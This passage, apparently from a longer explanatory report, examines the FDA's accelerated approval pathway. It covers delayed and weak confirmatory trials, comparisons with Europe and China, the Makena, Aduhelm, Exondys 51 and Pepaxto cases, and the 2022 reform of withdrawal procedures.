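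Rachel Sherman, who was principal deputy commissioner of the FDA until 2019, told NPR that the longer a drug is on sale without a confirmatory trial, the less likely anyone is to ever establish its benefit. Patients are already taking it, she said, and "the company is very happy selling it". In 1996 the FDA approved Proamatine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, and gave its maker four years to complete the confirmatory trials. Twelve years after approval, the company had still not met the requirement, and congressional auditors estimated that the drug had brought in nearly $238 million.

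Recruiting patients also becomes harder after approval. Before approval, joining a randomised trial may be a patient's only chance of getting the new drug. Afterwards a doctor can prescribe it, so a patient who wants it has little reason to join a trial that gives some patients, often half, the older treatment.

Families may want a drug even while evidence for it is missing. In 2004 the FDA approved Clolar, a leukaemia drug for children, on trials involving 66 children, fewer than a third of whom responded. Kristi Alcayaga's teenage son Michael received it ten years later and died soon afterwards. She did not remember anyone telling her that the drug had not been shown to prolong life, but she told NPR she would have wanted it anyway, because he had no other options. The FDA converted Clolar to regular approval in July 2022, nearly 18 years after it went on sale. NPR could not tell which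 study in the public trial registry had satisfied the original requirement.

Companies sometimes give up an approval because they cannot enrol enough patients in the confirmatory trial. Of the 23 US cancer drug approvals that were based on single-arm trials and had ended in withdrawal, Du and colleagues attributed two withdrawals to this problem and 16 to confirmatory trials that missed their goal.

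Other delays have little to do with incentives. BioPharma Dive lists changes in the standard of care and in a drug's ownership among the main causes. If a better treatment appears halfway through a trial, the control group is receiving outdated care, and doctors may no longer be willing to enrol patients. The Amgen staff examined 12 approvals for which the FDA had accepted later dates. In four of them, patients' cancers were progressing more slowly than expected, so the data took longer to collect.

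Starting the confirmatory trial before approval, as the makers of the early HIV drugs did, helps with several of these problems. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer indications that moved from accelerated to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. The head start may not account for the whole difference, because companies may start early on the drugs they believe in most, but it removes at least the time needed to design and open a trial from the wait after approval.

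For decades the FDA recommended, but did not require, that confirmatory trials be under way before it granted early approval. In 2022 NPR looked at the studies still outstanding and found that 42% had either begun more than a year after approval or not begun at all. Four had not started after more than ten years. That December, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that trials be under way before approval.

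### How many trials are late

The US health department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviewed the programme after the disputed 2021 approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. As of May 2022, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Most of those trials were not yet due, but 35 approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

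Those 35 approvals covered 18 drugs. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on these drugs from 2018 to 2021, or about $250 million per drug per year. Some of the drugs may work, but the programmes were paying for a benefit that nobody had verified.

Other researchers have reported quite different rates of lateness. *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that Anjali Deshmukh, a law professor at Georgia State University, and her colleagues found that 54% of 177 follow-up trials had missed their due dates. The Amgen staff called only three approvals "delinquent". The counts differ mainly in which trials they include and which deadline they apply.

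| Source | What it counted | Deadline | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | Approvals with unfinished trials in May 2022 | Original date | 35 of 104 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, in Eglovitch | All follow-up trials for approvals from 2012 to July 2021, finished or not | Agreed date | 54% of 177 |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | Approvals still waiting after more than 3.2 years at the end of 2021 | Original or revised date | 3 of 30 |
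| Du and colleagues | Single-arm cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation in August 2025 | Date the FDA required | 18 of 67 |

The inspector general's count leaves out any trial that finished late, which is one reason Deshmukh's figure is higher. In the Amgen count, a trial is on time if the FDA has agreed to a new date, and 12 of the 22 on-time approvals qualified only because of this rule. Another five approvals are in a separate group called "dangling" because their trials had failed to confirm a benefit but the drugs were still on sale. Moving a deadline tells patients nothing new about whether to take the drug, so the original date is the fairer measure of how long they wait. The revised date is more useful for judging whether a company is neglecting its duty.

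Du and colleagues also looked at China, which has its own conditional approval for cancer drugs. Only four of its 78 unconfirmed approvals were overdue (5%), against 18 of 67 in the United States (27%). China may be enforcing deadlines better, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- China's approvals are newer. Their number grew from 2020 to 2022, and nearly three-quarters of the deadlines that Du and colleagues could check allowed three to five years. Many had probably not yet arrived by August 2025.
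- For drugs that both countries approved early, China's approval came about three years later on average. Some companies applied there only after a trial elsewhere had confirmed the benefit.
- China's requirements were vaguer. Regulators there specified what the confirmatory trial had to measure for only two of the 69 drugs with published reviews. The FDA left it open for 42 of 161.

China did convert its drugs to full approval sooner, in a median of 2.3 years compared with 2.9. For the same reasons, that difference may reflect when companies applied more than how well China supervises them.

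### Why the best drugs are confirmed soonest

In Tibau and colleagues' study, the drugs that turned out to help patients most received regular approval fastest. The table gives the median number of years from accelerated to regular approval.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Confirmatory trial showed better quality of life | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Confirmatory trial earned a high rating for benefit | 2.3 | 3.9 |
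| Boxed warning at accelerated approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The ratings come from a scale devised by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which weighs longer life, side effects and quality of life.

Part of the explanation is statistical. A trial that measures survival can report once enough patients have died for the comparison to be reliable. Call the death rate on the new drug, divided by the death rate on the older treatment, the hazard ratio (HR). With two equal groups, 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of deaths needed is roughly:

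d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

A trial needs about 65 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that halves the death rate (a hazard ratio of 0.5), but about 630 if the drug cuts the rate by a fifth (a hazard ratio of 0.8). A strong effect can therefore show up in a much smaller or shorter trial.

Companies also have a stronger incentive to finish when their early data are encouraging. Whatever the causes, a long wait is a reason for caution about a drug, and Tibau and colleagues advised patients and cancer doctors to treat it that way. However, the main analysis covered only approvals that the FDA had converted, leaving out 34 still in progress, and some trials run late because patients are living longer than expected.

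### Trials that finish without answering the question

A company can also complete its trial on schedule without showing that patients live longer or feel better. Stricter deadlines would not fix this problem of weak evidence.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years to produce results. Twenty (43%) showed longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, 19 showed neither, and seven had no results yet. Among the 39 with results, about half showed at least one of these benefits.

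Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, and only ten had been withdrawn. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, 14 of the 29 extended patients' lives, and seven of those also improved their quality of life.

The researchers then looked at all 48 conversions among early approvals from 2013 to 2023. Nineteen were based on longer survival. They classed the other 29 (60%) as relying on surrogate measures. Of these, 21 relied on progression-free survival, which is the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, and seven on tumour response. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. A surrogate had justified the early approval, and the same surrogate or another one was then used to confirm it.

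The FDA often asks for a measure of success other than overall survival. Among the 161 US approvals that Du and colleagues studied, it asked for overall survival in 39, progression-free survival in 45 and tumour response in 31.

Regulators have reasons to accept a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial. In a slow-growing cancer, a survival result might take ten years. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival even if the drug works. Holding back a tumour may also spare patients pain, but researchers can check this directly by asking patients about their quality of life. In Tibau and colleagues' cohort, only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials had reported quality-of-life results, and 14 of those 35 found an improvement.

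Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one also weakens the FDA's bargaining power. Edward Cliff, the senior researcher on the 2024 study, said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that after conversion it is harder to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug. The FDA already loses some bargaining power at the first approval. If it then converts the approval based on a surrogate measure, it gives up the rest before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

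Sometimes the confirmatory trial also studies different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the FDA granted regular approval for a different indication, usually a broader one and often for treatment at an earlier stage. Such a trial can recruit more easily because those patients cannot get the drug under its existing label. But doctors may learn less from it about the very sick patients for whom the FDA first approved the drug.

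### What patients gained by not waiting

The case for accelerated approval rests on the drugs that patients could take for years before their benefit was confirmed. Imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the standard example. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner than ordinary approval would have.

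*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much longer people on Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over, lived because of early access. It covers 90 cancer indications that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. The estimate combines the number of patients who used each drug before its conversion to regular approval or its withdrawal with survival results from clinical trials. About 179,000 patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

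Very few patients gained the average amount. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of all the years of life gained. Of the 90 indications, 41 had no estimated gain and four had an estimated loss. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

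The breast cancer indications that did not prolong life stayed under accelerated approval longer than those that did. The three that prolonged life spent an average of 16 months under it, compared with 36 months for the other three. Some 31,000 patients gained about 1,650 years of life in total, an average of 19 days each.

To calculate these totals, Naci and colleagues counted drugs without survival data as having no benefit, which could understate the gains. When they could not tell which of several similar indications a patient had, they assigned the patient to the one with the best survival result, which could overstate the gains. They also tested other assumptions and found that their overall findings held.

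The Amgen staff viewed the programme more favourably. They argued that some failures were to be expected when drugs are approved quickly, and that Congress should not redesign the programme around a few outliers. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 139 of the 278 accelerated approvals to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years, and 32 had ended in withdrawal. Amgen sells cancer drugs and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the counts come from public FDA records and are close to the inspector general's.

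The disagreement is mostly about what conversion proves. Of the approvals that had reached an outcome, 81% had been converted, and the Amgen staff treated each of these as a confirmed clinical benefit. If 60% of recent cancer conversions relied on surrogates, as Liu and colleagues found, then many of those benefits are still predictions. The 3.2-year median also somewhat understates the wait, because it leaves out approvals that are still pending, which were 102 of the 167 granted from 2012 to 2021.

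Patients can reasonably disagree about how much uncertainty to accept in a drug. Lorraine McCartin had advanced breast cancer and was running out of treatments in 2010, when the FDA refused accelerated approval to the drug Kadcyla. She and her husband made 16 trips from New England to Virginia to get it through a special access programme, and her tumours disappeared in less than a year. Her recovery explains why the McCartins campaign for more early approvals, though one case cannot show how well a drug works in general.

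### Europe's yearly renewal

The European Union's counterpart, conditional marketing authorisation, began in 2006 under a regulation from the European Commission (2006). EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the first ten years, lists four criteria. The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks, it must fill an unmet medical need, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the value of having the medicine at once must exceed the risk of not having those data yet.

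To renew its authorisation each year, the company must apply at least six months before the authorisation expires and submit an interim report on the studies it is required to do, according to *Conditional marketing authorisation*, from the drug-pricing research network PPRI. The EMA reviews these "specific obligations" annually and publishes them.

By June 2016 the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations and 17 were still conditional, though none of those 17 had been conditional for more than five years. Companies had withdrawn the other two, both for pandemic flu vaccines, for commercial reasons. Complete data took about four years on average to arrive, no faster than in the United States.

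The EMA reported that companies had a good record of meeting their obligations. Only 11 of 87 obligations had extensions of more than a year. Companies had submitted data for 61 obligations, and for 20 of those they did so more than a month early. Most of the required studies were already under way when the EMA made them a requirement. Difficulty recruiting patients was a common reason for delays.

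Outside researchers found a worse record for cancer drugs. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared the status, as of December 2018, of the clinical studies that the EMA and the FDA required after approval. Half of the EMA approvals with such requirements still had studies outstanding, and all of these were behind schedule. Among the approvals whose required studies were all complete, only one had met every deadline. The median delay was ten months in Europe and zero in the United States, but the American figure included five cases in which the FDA had released the company from its obligation and counted it as fulfilled on time.

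The same study offers some support for making approval conditional. In Europe, the median delay was six months for conditional authorisations and 29 months for ordinary approvals that came with required studies. In the United States, it was zero for accelerated approvals and 17.5 months for ordinary ones. Companies seem to finish required studies sooner when their approval depends on it, though the samples are small and regulators may watch conditional drugs more closely for other reasons.

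It is harder to say whether the yearly renewal adds much to that. In the scheme's first ten years, the EU did not revoke or suspend any conditional authorisation. Either every drug deserved to stay, or regulators were reluctant to take a medicine away from patients who were using it. The EU has since granted conditional authorisations more often. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports 89 by the end of 2023, 42 of them from the previous four years.

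### The adaptive pathways pilot

In March 2014 the EMA began to explore a more gradual approach called "adaptive pathways". Regulators would first authorise a medicine for a small group of patients likely to benefit most. The company would go on collecting evidence, and regulators would widen or narrow the indication as results came in. Mondaq's *EMA publishes report on adaptive pathways pilot project* explains that the approach relied on powers regulators already had and was not a new legal route.

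Approving a drug for a small market first should, in principle, give the company a stronger incentive to finish the trial, because it needs good evidence to reach a larger market. Under accelerated approval, a company may already have most of its market and risks losing it when the trial results come in.

The pilot drew 62 applications, and the EMA turned down most. The EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (2016) gives the main reasons: some plans left no room to expand the drug's approved use in stages, some were for diseases without an unmet need, and some drugs were too far along in development for the company to change its plans. Only seven proposals reached formal advice. For six of these, the company consulted the EMA together with the national bodies that assess whether a medicine is worth paying for.

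The EMA judged the pilot positively. Its *Adaptive pathways* said the pilot had shown that regulators, assessment bodies, doctors and patients could agree in advance on a plan for collecting data throughout a medicine's life. Brennan (2016) reported in *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends* that the agency also accepted that patients needed a larger say and that it had to define sound methods for using "real-world" data (data from ordinary medical care).

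Critics thought the second of these problems was fatal. Germany's drug assessment institute, IQWiG, objected in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2016) that neither the industry nor the EMA had a workable idea of how such data could support reliable conclusions about benefit and harm after approval. The European Consumer Organisation saw risks for patients and complained of a lack of transparency. The International Society of Drug Bulletins, the Medicines in Europe Forum and the Nordic Cochrane Centre called the pilot "clearly a failure" in a joint response (ISDB, MiEF and NCC, 2016) and said that no fundamental change in regulation should rest on information the EMA kept secret for commercial reasons.

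The objection about data is strong. Comparisons based on ordinary care gave conflicting results about Vioxx for years, until a placebo-controlled trial settled the matter. Such comparisons are likely to be even less reliable for measuring a modest benefit, because doctors choose who gets a new drug, and those patients may be fitter or sicker than the rest. The pilot could not resolve the dispute because it tested whether companies and regulators could agree on a plan, and did not follow the drugs long enough to show whether companies would carry the plans out.

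## What happens when the confirmatory evidence fails or never comes?

If a confirmatory trial fails, US law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw the approval. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, kept its approval for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed.

### Makena

The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 for women pregnant with one baby who had previously had a spontaneous premature birth. In the trial behind the approval, fewer women on Makena than on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial was too limited to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one, called PROLONG.

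PROLONG enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first trial. It found no significant improvement in the babies' health and did not reproduce the reduction in early births that had justified the approval.

Removing the drug then took several more years. Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, set out most of the sequence in a report to the agency's leaders. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, and other FDA records give these dates:

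- 2019: the PROLONG results came out. In October the FDA consulted its outside advisers, who split 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawal.
- October 2020: the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal. The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later and got extra time to file its evidence, which it did in December.
- August 2021: the FDA granted the hearing, more than eight months after the evidence arrived. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, had stepped aside because she had worked on the matter earlier, so the chief scientist took her place.
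- August 2021 to October 2022: the two sides argued over documents and procedure while Witten settled disputes, drafted questions and recruited specialists for the advisory panel.
- October 2022: the hearing lasted three days.
- January 2023: Witten recommended withdrawal and gave both sides until 6 March to respond.
- 6 April 2023: the commissioner and the chief scientist withdrew approval of Makena and, according to a notice from the FDA (2023), of eight generic applications that relied on it.

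Procedure and arguments about trials that had already finished took up the 30 months between the proposal and the removal. Covis, which had bought the original manufacturer during the dispute, agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but blamed the choice of patients. Most of the women in that trial lived outside the United States, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and they had a lower risk of premature birth than the women in the first trial.

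Covis proposed keeping the drug on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another trial. It had identified this group from 87 of the 1,708 women in PROLONG, using a new measure of success. Analysts who search for a favourable subgroup after a trial fails will often find one by chance. If a drug does nothing and analysts test it in 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Covis called its own analysis "hypothesis generating". It also reported that women with the most severe recent history did best on the drug in PROLONG, but FDA staff did not find that pattern when they ran the same analysis on the first trial.

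Several outside groups wanted to keep Makena on the market. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that PROLONG, a trial of mostly white European women, should count for less than evidence from women of colour in the United States, who bear more of the burden of premature birth. Her concern was reasonable, but race did not explain the difference between the trials. FDA explained in *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* that about 60% of the women in the first trial were Black, and that the drug had seemed to work in both Black and non-Black women. PROLONG showed no effect in either group.

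Covis also argued that another trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. Most of the advisory panel disagreed. Its patient representative said that if she could get the drug by prescription, she would do that rather than risk receiving a placebo. One member thought instead that withdrawal would make women wary of joining a trial. Witten agreed with the majority but said the FDA should base its decision on the balance of benefit and risk, whatever the effect on research.

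The panel voted 15 to 0 that the PROLONG trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena prevented premature birth. It also voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during a new trial. Several members stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless, but the rules did not require such proof to withdraw it. The drug also had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions.

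Many doctors had stopped using Makena long before the FDA acted. Covis told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena* (2023) reports that the company had begun a voluntary withdrawal before the final decision. Even then, the FDA accepted that some doctors might use up their remaining stock, and pharmacies could still mix their own versions of the active ingredient under certain conditions.

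### Aduhelm

Aduhelm left the market without withdrawal proceedings. Biogen developed it to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After analysing more of the data, it reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly, while the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 said no and the other was uncertain.

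The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It used the accelerated route, with the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate endpoint, and gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. But in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug.

In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments. The FDA therefore never had to decide whether to withdraw the drug, and the trial never showed whether the drug helped patients. A company that abandons a drug usually has no commercial reason to finish studying it.

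### Exondys 51

Exondys 51, like Elevidys, is a Sarepta treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Exondys 51 makes cells skip exon 51, a section of the genetic instructions for dystrophin, so that patients with certain mutations can make a shortened form of the protein.

According to a summary from West Virginia University, the median increase in dystrophin after 48 weeks in one study was only 0.1% of the level in healthy adults. FDA reviewers objected that this was too little to predict a benefit. Woodcock, who then ran the drug centre, overruled them in September 2016, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. More than six years later, Califf was one of the two officials who withdrew Makena.

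The trial that the FDA required may not settle whether Exondys 51 works. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency asked only whether higher doses do more good, not whether the drug slows the disease overall. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen* describes a trial of 160 boys aged 4 to 13. In the main part, each boy receives a weekly dose of 30 (the approved dose), 100 or 200 mg per kilogram for up to 144 weeks, and nobody receives a placebo. If boys on the higher doses do better, the drug probably has some effect, although the approved dose might still be too weak to help. If all three groups do equally well, the drug might work at every dose or at none.

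The trial began in July 2020, almost four years after approval. The change history in DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen* shows that Sarepta first expected to finish in October 2024, later moved the date to 2026, and completed the trial on 7 September 2026. Sarepta's third-quarter highlights that November did not include the trial's findings, and the drug was still on sale ten years after approval without a confirmed benefit.

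Two similar Sarepta drugs, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, did go through a placebo-controlled trial, which took nine years and enrolled 225 boys. After 96 weeks, boys on the drugs climbed four steps slightly faster than boys on placebo, by 0.05 steps per second, according to Sarepta (2025). If the drugs did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* adds that the company had replaced the trial's main measure, a six-minute walking test, less than a year before.

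Sarepta argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had distorted the results. When it left out 57 boys whose treatment overlapped with the pandemic, the difference rose to 0.11 steps per second but was still not statistically significant. The company applied for full approval of both drugs anyway, citing the trial and studies of patients in ordinary care. The FDA accepted the applications for review and set a target date of 28 February 2027 for its decision.

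Sarepta considers evidence from ordinary care essential when a disease is rare and does its damage over many years. Pat Furlong, who founded the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, welcomed the FDA's flexibility. Rarity does make trials slow, but Sarepta recruited enough boys for a controlled trial, and that trial's result should carry more weight than comparisons without random assignment. The company also has a lot at stake, because Exondys 51 and these two drugs brought in $240.3 million in the third quarter of 2026.

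### What went wrong inside the FDA

The health department's inspector general also checked whether other early approvals had the same problems as Aduhelm's. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), covers a sample of 24 drugs and raises concerns about Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena. The FDA had approved each one despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both.

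Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that for Aduhelm and Exondys 51, the FDA also relied on analyses that were not in the companies' original plans. Companies normally choose their analysis before seeing the results, because otherwise they could try several and present the most favourable. Covis's search for a subgroup carried the same risk.

Record-keeping was another problem. The FDA's files showed 13 meetings with Biogen about Aduhelm, while congressional investigators had found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. Close contact can help a company design better trials, but without complete records outsiders cannot tell whether the agency was giving advice or helping build the case for approval.

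Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* took the inspector general's report as evidence that Aduhelm was generally an outlier. The inspector general found no such concerns about the other 21 drugs. Overruling a reviewer can also be right, since reviewers can be too cautious. But none of the three disputed drugs has since shown a confirmed benefit. Two are off the market, and the trial for the third, Exondys 51, was late.

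The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of meetings, and the FDA had made that change by May 2026. The inspector general also recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, an internal advisory group, must review an application. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed that recommendation in May 2026 even though the agency had not acted on it. Senior officials can therefore still decide case by case whether a disputed approval goes to the council.

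### How many patients took drugs that later lost approval

In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) measured how widely doctors used cancer drugs for indications that companies later withdrew. They chose five indications with failed confirmatory trials and examined the health records of 4,342 patients treated between 2016 and 2022. Between accelerated approval and withdrawal, eligible patients started 1,361 treatments with one of these drugs, 26.1% of all the treatments they started.

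After the failed trials were published, the drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5% to 15.7%, but many doctors kept prescribing them. The table shows four of the indications. The fifth, nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, ended before its failed trial was published.

| Cancer and drug | Months from published failure to withdrawal | Share of new treatments before the failure | Share after it |
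|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast, atezolizumab | 3 | 24.1% | 8.6% |
| Liver, nivolumab | 22 | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Bladder, atezolizumab | 36 | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Stomach, pembrolizumab | 37 | 71.4% | 38.6% |

Parikh and colleagues studied only indications that had failed, and just five of the 15 withdrawn since 2009, because the others had too few patients or too little follow-up. Their figure of a quarter therefore does not apply to all cancer patients. Nor were the drugs necessarily useless, since a failed trial means that the drug did no better than standard care, which may itself have helped. Still, some of these patients passed up an established treatment for one without a proven advantage. Doctors could also keep prescribing the drugs off-label after the withdrawals, because all of them remained on sale for other cancers.

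### Which approvals are most likely to fail

Some of the risk that an indication will be withdrawn is visible when it is approved. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The study compared the indications that gained regular approval with those that were withdrawn, using only information available at the time of accelerated approval.

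| At accelerated approval | Odds ratio for withdrawal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early trial showed low benefit on the European oncology scale | 4.63 | 1.50 to 14.33 |
| FDA had designated the drug a "breakthrough therapy" | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.75 |
| Drug targeted a particular genetic change in the cancer | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.80 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event between two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of drugs with stronger early results were withdrawn, their odds of withdrawal would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. An odds ratio of 4.63 would put the odds for drugs with weaker ones at 0.51, or a 34% chance of withdrawal. The confidence intervals are wide because there were only 31 withdrawals.

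The breakthrough designation goes to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments, so it partly measures the same thing as the benefit scale. Drugs aimed at a genetic change may do better because doctors can test for the patients most likely to respond. Two-thirds of the early trials that the researchers could score showed low benefit, yet most of the indications in the study went on to regular approval. A rule that refused every drug with a low score would therefore also keep out many that the FDA later accepted.

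Starting the confirmatory trial early seemed to lower the risk of withdrawal, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several factors at once. Among indications that were withdrawn, those with a trial under way at approval were removed sooner, after a median of 3.8 years on the market compared with 7.3 years for those without one. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because confirmatory data were missing, so patients and doctors never learned whether the drug worked in those cases.

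### Why removal is hard

A company has a right to be heard before it loses an approval, partly because the regulator may be wrong. The lung cancer drug Iressa failed to prolong survival in a trial whose results came out in 2004, and the FDA then limited it to patients who were already benefiting. Further research showed that it worked in people whose tumours carried a particular mutation, and in 2015 the FDA approved it for them. Covis cited Iressa as a precedent for keeping Makena, but the comparison was weak because Covis had no similar biological marker to identify women who would respond.

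Patients who have done well on a drug often oppose its removal, and some described their experience at the Makena hearing. Their accounts were sincere, but a woman who takes Makena and gives birth at full term cannot know what would have happened without it. Most women on placebo in PROLONG also avoided an early birth. In Duchenne, boys decline at different speeds, so a family can easily credit a drug for a slow decline. Patients who did badly have less reason to campaign. For some diseases there is also nothing else to try, and Makena had been the only approved drug for its purpose.

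A regulator also has reasons of its own to hesitate. Withdrawal draws attention to the original decision, and the official who made it may still be in charge. Political pressure can also be intense. In 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw Proamatine, a blood pressure drug whose trials were years overdue, but dropped the plan within weeks after patients and doctors protested. Twelve years later Covis cited that reversal to argue for keeping Makena on the market, which made the FDA's proposal to withdraw Makena harder to defend.

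### The 2022 reform and Pepaxto

Congress tried to shorten the process with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law in December 2022. It was too late for Makena, because the new procedure did not cover withdrawals that the FDA had already proposed. The law made these main changes:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards.
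- Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. Before, they reported once a year.
- A company that fails to pursue the trial with due diligence breaks the law, which gives the FDA a penalty short of removing the drug.
- A written process replaces the public hearing. The FDA must explain its reasons, invite public comment, offer the company a meeting and consider a written appeal. The company can also ask for an advisory committee meeting if no committee has yet considered the issue.

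The FDA first used this procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. The Swedish company Oncopeptides had won accelerated approval for it in February 2021. The drug's confirmatory trial was already well advanced and produced results within months. Pepaxto delayed the growth of the cancer, but patients taking it lived a median of about 20 months, compared with 25 months on the older treatment. The difference could have been due to chance, but the FDA warned doctors in July 2021 that the drug might be shortening lives.

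Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021 and asked the FDA to withdraw its approval. The company reversed that request in January 2022, arguing that some groups of patients had benefited. European regulators partly agreed and authorised the drug that August for a narrower group. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 in September that the benefits did not outweigh the risks for the US indication. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023, rejected the company's appeal and withdrew approval in February 2024.

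| | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| Confirmatory trial failed | 2019 | July 2021 |
| FDA proposed withdrawal | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| FDA withdrew approval | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| Time from proposal to withdrawal | 30 months | Under 8 months |

The new procedure was much faster, although Pepaxto was an easier case. The company was no longer selling the drug in the United States, the trial suggested that it caused harm, and the advisers had met before the formal proposal. The FDA still took two years after the trial failed to make that proposal, and the law sets no deadline for this step. The law also still lets a company argue its case. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, even companies that do not start their trials early can expect an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

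In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA explained how it intends to use its power over the start of trials. It would generally count a trial as under way if patients had begun to enrol, the target completion date was realistic, and the company's progress gave good reason to expect the trial to finish on time. Without the enrolment requirement, a company could satisfy the rule with a plan and a list of hospitals. The agency allowed for exceptions, notably for some rare diseases, where patients are hard to recruit. Drugs like Exondys 51 might qualify.

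### Have the delays become shorter?

Withdrawals of cancer indications have become more common. Of the 31 that Tibau and colleagues counted by August 2024, 24 came in the previous five years. But many of these came before the new law. In April 2021, for example, the FDA's cancer advisers reviewed four of the five indications that Parikh and colleagues studied, and three of the five ended within the next six months. Public scrutiny can evidently speed up withdrawals under the old rules too.

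The evidence on late trials is less encouraging. Du and colleagues found that more than a quarter of unconfirmed single-arm cancer approvals in the United States were still overdue for confirmation in August 2025. Their count differs too much from the inspector general's 2022 count to establish a trend.

A fair test would follow drugs approved since the law took effect and compare them with earlier ones. Cancer indications have typically taken about three years to move from accelerated to regular approval and nearly four to reach withdrawal. Many drugs approved in 2023 and 2024 would therefore still have no outcome at the end of 2026, even if their trials were on schedule.

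## What does approval before sale cost, and what happens when reviewers are hurried?

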